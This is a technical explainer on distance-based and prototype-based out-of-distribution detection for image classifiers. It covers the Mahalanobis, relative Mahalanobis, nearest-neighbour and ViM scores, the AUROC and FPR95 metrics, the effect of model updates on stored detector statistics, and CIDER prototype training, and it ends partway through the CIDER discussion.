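# Distance-based and prototype-based out-of-distribution detection, and what model updates do to it

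## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For these classifiers, an OOD input is usually a picture of something not on the list. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also showed how to test detectors on existing datasets.

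Many detectors use distance, flagging an input when the network's internal representation of it lies far from those of the training data. Changing the network's weights moves these representations, so a detector fitted beforehand may measure distance from outdated positions. How much this harms detection depends on what the detector stores and how researchers score it.

### Why a confident answer is not enough

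Consider a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of a fox, a case that Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use. The input is the picture, an array of pixel values. The network's layers turn it into a feature, a long vector of numbers at the last layer before the output. The output layer then turns the feature into one number per class, the class score or logit. Finally the softmax function converts the logits into percentages:

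pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here fₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The percentages always add up to 100, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to none of the classes.

Suppose the fox gets a logit of 6 for dog and 1 for cat. The softmax gives 99.3% dog. A real dog with logits of 11 and 6 also gets 99.3%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. A high percentage therefore means only that dog scored well above cat, and the animal may be neither.

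Ordinary training does not prevent a classifier from giving a confident label to an input unlike its training data. A network that separates cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish them, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even an airplane may share enough of those features to get a confident label. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

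### Scores, thresholds and two families of detector

A detector assigns each input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), higher scores mean more familiar inputs, so the detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark, reverses the sign. The two conventions are equivalent, but the difference can confuse readers comparing papers. Post-hoc detectors work on a trained network without retraining it.

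Researchers usually set the threshold using only in-distribution (ID) data. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, for example, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) set it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model gives its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it works better than the fox example suggests. The noise images scored 91% on average, but most real digits scored higher, and a random digit outscored a random noise image 90% of the time. The score can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is badly wrong as a probability.

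Liu and colleagues argue that the softmax throws away information by cancelling the overall size of the logits. Their energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Low energy indicates a familiar input, so detectors use −E as the score. This score is about 6 for the invented fox and about 11 for the dog, although softmax gave both a confidence of 99.3%. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Softmax confidence separates such inputs less well because its logarithm equals the largest logit plus the energy. On familiar inputs, the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two partly cancel.

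Distance-based detectors use features instead of logits. They measure how far an input's feature lies from the training features, or from a prototype, a vector that represents a class or part of one. They don't have to choose between cat and dog, but they can't make a distinction that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. The dogs' features fell among the cats', and the detector rated an image from a trained class as more familiar than a dog only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

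Logit-based scores have a different weakness, because uncertainty about the label can make a familiar image score as unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that usually has 1,000 classes, contain several labelled objects, so the classifier is rightly uncertain which label to give even though the pictures are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with unknown ones, logit-based scores ranked them correctly only about 60% of the time.

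Detectors also differ in what they store, which matters when the network's weights are updated. A softmax or energy detector stores one fitted number, its threshold. A distance-based detector also stores class means, and often covariances (which record how the features spread) or a bank of training features. All of these come from a particular set of weights. After an update, they are old statistics if the detector keeps using them, and refitted statistics if they are recomputed with the new network.

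### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every paper reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Many also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. This is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

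A made-up example with ten inputs of each kind shows how they work:

- **ID scores:** 96, 91, 88, 84, 80, 77, 71, 66, 60, 45
- **OOD scores:** 73, 54, 49, 41, 38, 33, 29, 22, 17, 10

Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives 100 pairs. Six ID inputs outscore the OOD input at 73, nine outscore each of those at 54 and 49, and all ten outscore each of the remaining seven. That makes 6 + 18 + 70 = 94 correct pairs, so the AUROC is 94%. With ten ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold is 45. Three of the ten OOD inputs are also accepted at that threshold, so FPR95 is 30%.

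The measures can disagree because AUROC covers every threshold and FPR95 only one. Across six unknown datasets, Liu and colleagues cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% by replacing the softmax score with an energy score, but this raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house-number dataset, FPR95 improved by 13 points while AUROC got slightly worse.

Neither measure tracks a threshold that stays put while the scores move. Suppose an update to the network adds 20 to every score in the example, or subtracts 30:

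| Situation | AUROC | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, threshold 45 | 94% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Scores up by 20, threshold still 45 | 94% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Scores down by 30, threshold still 45 | 94% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Scores down by 30, threshold reset to 15 | 94% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The ranking never changes, so AUROC stays at 94% even when the detector misses most of the unknown inputs or rejects 40% of the familiar ones. FPR95 also stays at 30%, because the usual calculation sets a new threshold from the current scores. An experiment that reports AUROC and FPR95 before and after an update has therefore reset the threshold, even if the paper doesn't mention it. It may still use the old class means, which can make the ranking worse, and refitting them is a separate step from resetting the threshold.

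Papers also differ in which group they count as "positive". Liu and colleagues use the ID inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use the OOD inputs. Under the second convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example it would be 40% instead of 30%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both versions published under the same name, and some papers with no stated definition. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

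### What a fixed threshold does in use

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested a single threshold across several datasets, as a deployed system must use. They applied ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, to a CIFAR-10 classifier and set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the unknown images in one dataset, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in the house numbers. AUROC fell only from 99.1% on the first dataset to 89.9% on the last, and many readers would still call 89.9% good.

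A threshold can give the wrong false-alarm rate even without a model update. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data to give 10% false alarms on familiar inputs, in 96 settings that covered images, text and documents. With the network unchanged, the rate on fresh familiar inputs was 19.4%, because their features had a different spread from those of the training data. A threshold set on held-out test data gave the intended 10%. A before-and-after experiment with a fixed threshold therefore needs to include the false-alarm rate from before the update, or researchers may attribute an existing error to the update.

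Engineers outside OOD research know the problem from routine retraining. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes security models that need constant retraining to keep up with new attacks. Each retraining changes the models' scores, which breaks the systems that rely on them. Berlin recalibrates the scores on benign samples so that a given score corresponds to the same false-alarm rate in every version. On one held-out test, that rate stayed within 2.3% of its target, in relative terms, for targets from 0.1% to 10%. These models separate malicious from benign inputs and are not OOD detectors, but their thresholds depend on the scale of the scores in the same way. The result suggests that a change in score scale, which is one part of the damage from an update, is easy to repair for anyone who still has familiar data to recalibrate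 on.

### Near, far and merely shifted

How hard detection is depends heavily on the unknown inputs. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous to use, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Low scores on near-OOD ImageNet data therefore partly reflect how the datasets were grouped. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differed from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also had an obviously different style. Because these definitions differ, "near-OOD" results from different papers are not always comparable.

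"OOD" can also describe a change in style. Tamang and colleagues apply the term both to the fox and to a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The fox is a semantic shift because it belongs to no known class, and the right response is to flag it. The dog is a covariate shift because its appearance is unusual but its label still applies, so a good classifier should answer "dog". Classifying such inputs correctly is called OOD generalisation, which is separate from OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a blurry dog as in-distribution.

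Detecting unknown classes can conflict with recognizing altered pictures of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors rely so heavily on changes of appearance that they easily reject altered pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues found that training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outlier images improved detection on most of their tests for unknown classes, but cut accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10%. An update that makes a model "more robust to OOD data" may therefore not improve its detection of unknown classes, and may even harm it.

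### The "feature manifold" and the updates that might distort it

Much of this literature describes familiar data as lying on a "feature manifold", which usually just means the region of feature space that familiar inputs occupy. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, such as the surface of a sphere, and some papers stay fairly close to that idea. *MaRS* (2026) trains a small network to compress and rebuild ID features, treats the rebuilt feature as a projection onto the manifold, and judges an input by the part of its feature that the projection does not reproduce. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) finds the directions in which training features vary least and takes movement along them as a sign that an input is off the manifold.

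In *Don't Break the Boundary*, Peng, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the term in the loose sense. They write that distance-based and prototype-based detectors depend entirely on the integrity of a precisely learned ID manifold, whose boundary is "highly sensitive and extremely susceptible to distortion from naive model updates". They make this strong claim in a review of earlier work, without citing a measurement of the sensitivity. Their own experiments cover one kind of update, the removal of classes, which developers may need after a privacy request or to correct a model.

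Other updates place different demands on a detector. Fine-tuning continues a general-purpose network's training on data for a narrower job. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) argues that this worsens general out-of-distribution detection on text by distorting features that are not specific to one task. Learning new classes in sequence changes which inputs count as unknown, since a fox is no longer unknown once the network has learned foxes. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. Systems can also adapt to unlabelled inputs after deployment. Some do so by changing the network's weights, but the detectors that Balachandran studies only add features to a stored bank, so their statistics change while the network does not.

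Gupta and colleagues say that distance-based detectors must be recalibrated after every round of learning if they are to work correctly. Recalibration requires passing familiar data through the updated network, including examples of the older classes, and a developer short of storage may not have kept those examples.

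## Distances measured in a finished network's features

A distance-based detector needs a rule for deciding when an input is too far away. The rule determines which unknown inputs the detector catches and what a developer would have to recompute after an update. Four rules recur in the literature: the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and a score called ViM.

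### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works on any finished classifier, using the features f(x) of the labelled training images:

1. Average the features of each class c to get its mean: μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(xᵢ), summing over the N_c images of that class.
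2. Subtract from every feature the mean of its own class, and pool the differences from all classes into one covariance matrix: Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest: d²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
4. Flag the input if d² exceeds a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of familiar inputs.

The Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary straight-line distance because the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ in the third step divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction. Suppose familiar features have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another. Moving two units along the first gives a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is not unusual, while moving two units along the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16. Ordinary distance would treat the two moves as equal. When Lee and colleagues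 tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on small ImageNet pictures, the Mahalanobis distance separated known from unknown images better than ordinary distance or softmax confidence did.

In an invented example, a network with two-number features is trained on two classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary Euclidean distance. In a two-dimensional Gaussian (the bell-shaped distribution), 95% of points lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from the mean, so a detector set to accept 95% of known inputs has a threshold of about 5.99. An unknown input at (0, 4) has a squared distance of 3² + 4² = 25 from either mean, so the detector flags it.

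The detector also flags an input at (3, 6), directly above the right-hand class, with a squared distance of 36. The best possible classifier for these two classes uses only the horizontal coordinate, so it would assign that input to the right-hand class with near certainty. Features are useful mainly because they retain differences that are lost in the class scores.

The basic score is decent but not outstanding on real images. Lee and colleagues used house numbers as unknown inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for softmax confidence. FPR95 was 45.5%, so the detector accepted nearly half of the house numbers. Two additions cut FPR95 to 3.6%. One slightly alters each input's pixels in the direction that raises its score, and the other combines distances from several layers of the network. But Lee and colleagues tuned these additions using 1,000 images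 from the same house-number dataset they tested on. When they used adversarial images for tuning instead (familiar pictures altered to fool the classifier), FPR95 was 24.2%.

### How far the Gaussian assumption holds

The squared distance measures unfamiliarity correctly if the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix. Under these assumptions, the probability of each class given a feature has exactly the softmax form, with weights μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹. Lee and colleagues use this result to justify the assumptions, inferring that the features of a softmax classifier "might" follow such Gaussians.

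The converse does not hold. In the two-class example, the ideal softmax classifier would stay the same if the heights of the points followed any other distribution, as long as it was the same for both classes and independent of the horizontal coordinate. Training a softmax classifier therefore puts little constraint on directions the classifier doesn't use, such as the vertical direction, in which (3, 6) stands out.

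In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption that each class's features are normally distributed and rejected it at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test rejects normality even when the departure is harmless, so this result alone doesn't discredit the detector. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found larger violations associated with poor detection in some networks, and repaired much of the damage by scaling all features to the same length.

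Even when the assumption holds, the covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) simulated two known classes and one unknown class, all Gaussian with the same covariance. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. A score that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 80% on the same data, which suggests that the estimated matrix was at fault. The gap was much smaller on real networks. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes) as the unknown, the density score reached 92.4% and the Mahalanobis score 90.5%. On easier pairs, the two were about level.

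Pooling all classes into one matrix eases this problem, because a million ImageNet images then contribute to a single estimate. The problem returns when a developer has to refit the detector after an update and has kept only a few old images. Once the class means are subtracted, n images from C classes provide at most n − C independent directions, and the matrix is invertible only if these span the feature space. With 1,000 classes and 2,048-dimensional features, the developer needs at least 3,048 images to refit the detector, unless they add an assumption about the matrix.

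### Relative Mahalanobis distance and near-OOD inputs

The Mahalanobis distance is good at catching far-OOD inputs and often poor on near-OOD ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain this by splitting the squared distance into its separate directions:

d² = Σⱼ lⱼ² / λⱼ

Here lⱼ is the feature's distance from the class mean along direction j, and λⱼ is the variance in that direction. For familiar inputs, every term averages about 1, whether or not the direction helps tell classes apart. A near-OOD input may differ from the known classes in only a few directions. The other directions add the same random variation to the sum as they would for a familiar input.

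Their simulation has 1,024 dimensions, and the unknown inputs differ from the known classes only in the first, where they lie eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. This adds 64 to their squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to the squared distance of known and unknown inputs alike, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs. The gap of 64 is not much larger than this variation, so the AUROC was only 83.1%, although the first dimension alone separates the two groups perfectly.

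The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts what all classes have in common. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and measures the distance to that as well:

RMD_c(x) = d²_c(x) − d²₀(x)

The score is the smallest value over the classes, and d²₀ is the distance to the overall Gaussian. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide, so the two terms cancel. In the simulation this raised the AUROC to 100%.

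Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Ren and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. They found that the unknown images lay clearly farther away than familiar images along the 120 directions of greatest variance, but about as far along the rest. The relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, but by only about one point when the two datasets were swapped. Among networks trained from scratch, the largest gain was on DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, from 53.1% to 69.0%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix to address the same weakness. This raised the plain distance's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%, and also improved the relative distance.

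The two-class example also shows a drawback of the subtraction. The overall Gaussian is centred at (0, 0), with a horizontal variance of 10 (1 within each class, plus 9 for the gap between them) and a vertical variance of 1. The input at (0, 4) has an overall distance of 16, so its relative distance is 25 − 16 = 9. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is now about 2.8, so the detector still flags it. But the input at (3, 6) has an overall distance of 36.9, so its relative distance is 36 − 36.9 = −0.9, the same as at the centre of the class, and the detector accepts it. Height adds the same amount to both distances and cancels in the subtraction, so the detector can't catch an input that is strange only in height.

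The relative distance doesn't always help on near-OOD data either. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained image network on CIFAR-100 and tested how well each distance detected CIFAR-10 images. The plain distance scored 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning had left few shared directions for the relative distance to cancel.

The DNA experiment is also relevant to model updates. As the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% during training, the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. Ren and colleagues don't mention reusing means from earlier in training, so the plain distance presumably got worse even with refitted statistics. If so, a better classifier can have features that suit a particular detector less, and recomputing the detector's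 statistics will not fix that.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues replace the Gaussian model with the stored feature vectors of the training images, each scaled to length 1. Their detector scales a new input's feature vector the same way, measures its straight-line distance to every stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the degree of unfamiliarity. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The method needs no class labels or matrix inverse.

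The distance doubles as an estimate of density, meaning how crowded with familiar features a region is. If k of the n stored features lie within r_k of the new one, then a fraction k/n of the data falls in a patch whose size grows as r_k to the power m − 1, where m is the number of values in a feature. (The power is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.) Dividing the fraction by the size gives the density:

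p(x) ≈ k / (b · n · r_k^(m−1))

where b is a constant. A small r_k therefore means a crowded, familiar region. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as the optimal statistical rule applied to these estimated densities, provided that unknown inputs are equally likely to turn up anywhere outside the crowded regions.

Near-OOD inputs don't meet that condition, because they gather close to the known classes. There is also little guarantee that the density estimate is accurate at this scale. Part of its error shrinks only as fast as (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which is still 0.997 when m = 2,048 and k/n = 1/1,000. For both reasons, support for the method has to come from experiments.

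The nearest-neighbour results are favourable overall but uneven. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 over five unknown datasets was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five, including the house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the pictures in two scenery datasets, against 18.5% and 47.8% for nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours had a much lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis (54.7% against 87.4%), although the energy score had a slightly better AUROC than either.

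On ImageNet, storing a random 1% of the training features, roughly ten images per class, worked as well as storing all of them. FPR95 was 54.3% with the small bank and 54.7% with the full one. Sun and colleagues note that the stored features need to be computed only once, after training. If the weights later change, the features have to be recomputed, which takes much less work with the small bank.

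*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a weakness of banks of raw features. Most training features lie near the centre of the bank, but a few lie far out, where near-OOD features also fall. If an unknown input lands beside one of these extreme training features, the detector treats it as familiar because it has a close neighbour. In the feature dimension the paper plots, extreme training features were on average farther from familiar test features than from near-OOD ones, which is the opposite of what a distance detector needs.

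Extreme features should harm the Mahalanobis detector in another way, by inflating the variance, which depends on squared differences from the mean. If 99 features differ from the mean by 1 along some direction and one differs by 10, the variance in that direction is roughly double what it would be if all 100 differed by 1, and every squared distance along it is roughly halved.

Feature Bank Enhancement clips extreme values in the stored training features and leaves the test inputs unchanged. In each dimension, it finds the range around the mean that holds a chosen percentage of the training values and moves any value outside that range to the nearest edge. On ImageNet, this lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR95 by 5.7 points on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs that Liu, Wu and colleagues count as near-OOD. They got their best results with NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour score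 that also uses the classifier's confidence. Clipping lowered its average FPR95 over five datasets from 27.9% to 25.3%. A detector based on Gaussians gained much less. Extreme features therefore explain some of the errors on near-OOD inputs, but most errors remain after clipping. Setting the percentage too low clips too many values and destroys useful information.

### The part of a feature outside the main subspace

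The features of familiar inputs vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which together form the principal subspace. A large component outside this subspace, called the residual, suggests that an input is unfamiliar, whichever class it resembles. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the ordinary class scores into a single score.

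The first step shifts the features so that the class scores depend on them without any added constants. The method then finds the directions in which the training features are largest overall, and keeps the top 1,000 for features with more than 1,500 numbers, or 512 for smaller ones. The length of whatever is left over is the residual, ‖r(x)‖. Residuals and logits have different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the average scaled residual of the training images equals their average top logit. The result serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, "unknown". The softmax probability of that class is the score:

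ViM(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (exp(α‖r(x)‖) + Σⱼ exp(fⱼ))

This probability ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r(x)‖ + E(x), where E is the energy score. ViM therefore adds a penalty to the energy score for features that lie outside the principal subspace.

On one large ImageNet network, the average AUROC over four unknown datasets was 78.5% for energy alone, 84.1% for the residual alone, 86.6% for Mahalanobis and 90.9% for ViM. ViM's advantage depends on a large residual. Texture images had an average residual of 8.2, and ViM reached 98.9% on them. The iNaturalist images had the smallest average residual, 4.7, and two scores based on the class outputs did better than ViM on them. On a second network, also trained on a much larger image collection, ViM and Mahalanobis scored nearly the same, at 96.2% and 96.0%.

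The 86.6% for Mahalanobis is far above the 55.5% that Sun and colleagues report for it on ImageNet. The networks and some of the unknown datasets differ, and the choice of layers may also matter. Wang and colleagues use only the last layer before the class scores. When they added earlier layers, as in the original method of Lee and colleagues, their average fell to 56%.

### Three unknown inputs, four verdicts

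The two-class example also works for the nearest-neighbour score and ViM. The nearest-neighbour score uses features scaled to length 1, so familiar features cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the unknown at (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), about 1.4 away from both. For ViM, suppose the principal subspace is the horizontal axis, so that a point's residual is its distance from that axis, and the logits are 3 and −3 times the horizontal coordinate, which fits these two classes. Then α is about 11.3. A third unknown input at (0.5, 0), between the classes, shows another difference between the scores. Higher values mean less familiar, and each threshold accepts about 95% of familiar inputs.

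| Unknown input | Mahalanobis (threshold 5.99) | Relative Mahalanobis (threshold 2.8) | Nearest neighbours (large bank) | ViM, as α‖r‖ + E (threshold 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), above the gap | 25: flag | 9: flag | flag | 44: flag |
| (3, 6), above the right-hand class | 36: flag | −0.9: accept | flag | 59: flag |
| (0.5, 0), in the gap | 6.25: flag | 6.2: flag | accept | −1.5: accept |

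The nearest-neighbour score misses the last input because scaling moves it to (1, 0), the middle of a familiar cluster. ViM misses it because the input has no residual and its energy isn't high enough to compensate. Plain Mahalanobis catches all three inputs, but only because the example has two dimensions and known variances. With a thousand shared dimensions added, random variation would hide the 6.25, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues.

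No detector performs best in every case on real data either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the top-performing group of detectors depends on how the features are arranged and how far the unknown data lie from the known data. An update that rearranges the features could therefore change which detector a developer should use, as well as the numbers that detector relies on.

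### What each detector stores

The table gives rough sizes for a network with 1,000 classes, about 1,000 training images per class, and features of 2,048 numbers. Each detector also stores a threshold.

| Detector | Stored from the training data | Approximate size | Needed to refit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means and one covariance matrix | 6 million numbers | Familiar images with labels |
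| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and a second matrix | 10 million | Familiar images with labels |
| Nearest neighbours | A feature for each image | 2 billion, or 20 million for a 1% sample | Familiar images |
| ViM | Principal directions and the constant α | 2 million | Familiar images |

Changing the network's weights can make any item in the second column out of date. The Mahalanobis detector's stored means can be in the wrong places, and its variances can fail to match the spread around the means. A nearest-neighbour bank can hold a million feature vectors that differ from those the network now produces for the same images. Feature Bank Enhancement adds clipping limits computed from the same old features, and the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector has a set of means and a matrix for every layer it uses.

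A model update makes only part of ViM outdated. The energy term in its score comes from the current network's logits, so it is always up to date. The shift in the first step depends only on the output layer's weights, so a developer can recompute it without any data. The principal directions and α do become outdated, and the score then adds a current energy to a residual from an old subspace.

Stored statistics can also change while the network stays fixed. Lee and colleagues add a new class to a finished classifier by computing its mean and blending its covariance into the shared matrix. They started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other half one at a time. Their method scored 40.0% on a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, against 32.7% for a softmax classifier whose output layer they retrained as each class arrived. The old class means needed no correction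 because the layers that produce the features had not changed.

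## Training a network around class prototypes

The detectors described so far use the features of an already trained network. Other methods change the training so that the features of each known class cluster tightly around a prototype and the prototypes lie far apart. This leaves more empty space between the classes, where an unknown input is easier to detect.

Ordinary classifier training leaves little such space. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, measured how much farther unknown images lay from the nearest class prototype than known images did. On CIFAR-10 the difference averaged 12 degrees after ordinary training and 30 degrees after supervised contrastive training, which pulls pairs of images from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. Their own method, CIDER, raised it to 42.5 degrees.

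### Directions on a sphere

These methods place features on a sphere, so they measure distance in degrees. A small extra network, the projection head, turns each feature into a vector of 128 numbers, and the method scales it to length 1. These vectors z lie on the unit hypersphere, a sphere in 128 dimensions, and differ only in direction. The product zᵀμ of a feature z and a prototype μ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

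The usual model for such features is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction:

p(z) = Z(κ) exp(κ μᵀz)

Here μ is the mean direction, which serves as the class prototype, and Z(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The concentration κ controls how tightly the features gather around μ. At κ = 0 they spread evenly over the whole sphere. If all classes are equally common and share one κ, the probability that z belongs to class c is

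P(c | z) = exp(μ_cᵀz / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼᵀz / τ)

where τ = 1/κ is the temperature. This is a softmax with cosine similarities in place of logits.

The distribution motivates the training but doesn't describe the trained features well. Ming and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which means κ = 10. In 128 dimensions, that gives a very loose cluster, with points typically more than 85 degrees from the mean direction. Their CIFAR-10 features ended up about 21 degrees from the prototypes, which would require a κ of about 900. The features become this tightly clustered because training rewards a high probability for the correct class, and so keeps tightening them well past the spread that κ = 10 implies.

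### How CIDER trains

CIDER repeats these steps for each batch of labelled images:

1. Compute the unit-length feature zᵢ of each image.
2. Move the prototype of that image's class slightly towards the feature: μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) zᵢ).
3. Compute the compactness loss, which is low when features lie closer to their own prototype than to the others: L_comp = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | zᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct class.
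4. Compute the dispersion loss, which is low when the prototypes lie far apart: L_dis = (1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(μᵢᵀμⱼ / τ) ].
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce L_dis + 2 L_comp.

The second step makes each prototype a moving average of recent features. If a prototype points at 0 degrees and a new feature at 20 degrees, α = 0.95 moves the prototype by about 1 degree and α = 0.5 moves it by 10. Averaging over the whole training set would be more exact, but the average would need recomputing after every batch because the network changes. The dispersion loss changes the network, and the prototypes move only as the features change. When Ming and colleagues instead let training adjust the prototypes directly on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was about 5 points worse and varied more between runs.

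A small example shows why dispersion should help. Suppose the cat prototype is at 0 degrees on a circle and the dog prototype is at 60. A cat picture at 20 degrees has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the cat prototype and 0.77 to the dog prototype, and the softmax gives 85% cat. A fox halfway between the prototypes has a similarity of 0.87 to each, which is hard to distinguish from the cat picture's 0.94. If the dog prototype moves to 120 degrees and the fox stays halfway, the fox's similarity to each prototype falls to 0.50 while the cat picture's stays at 0.94. The fox is then easy to detect, although the classifier labels the cat correctly in both arrangements.

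The example assumes that the fox stays halfway, but the training data contains no foxes, and neither loss controls where a fox's feature lands. If the network gives foxes the same features as dogs, moving the dog prototype moves the foxes with it.

### What the two losses contribute

At test time CIDER by default uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature, the score from the previous section, rather than the distance to its prototypes. Supervised contrastive training can use the same score and network, so the two training methods can be compared directly. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a ResNet-34 network and five unknown datasets, average FPR95 was 60.2% after contrastive training and 46.9% after CIDER. With the Mahalanobis score, the figures were 67.2% and 44.4%, so the gain came from the features.

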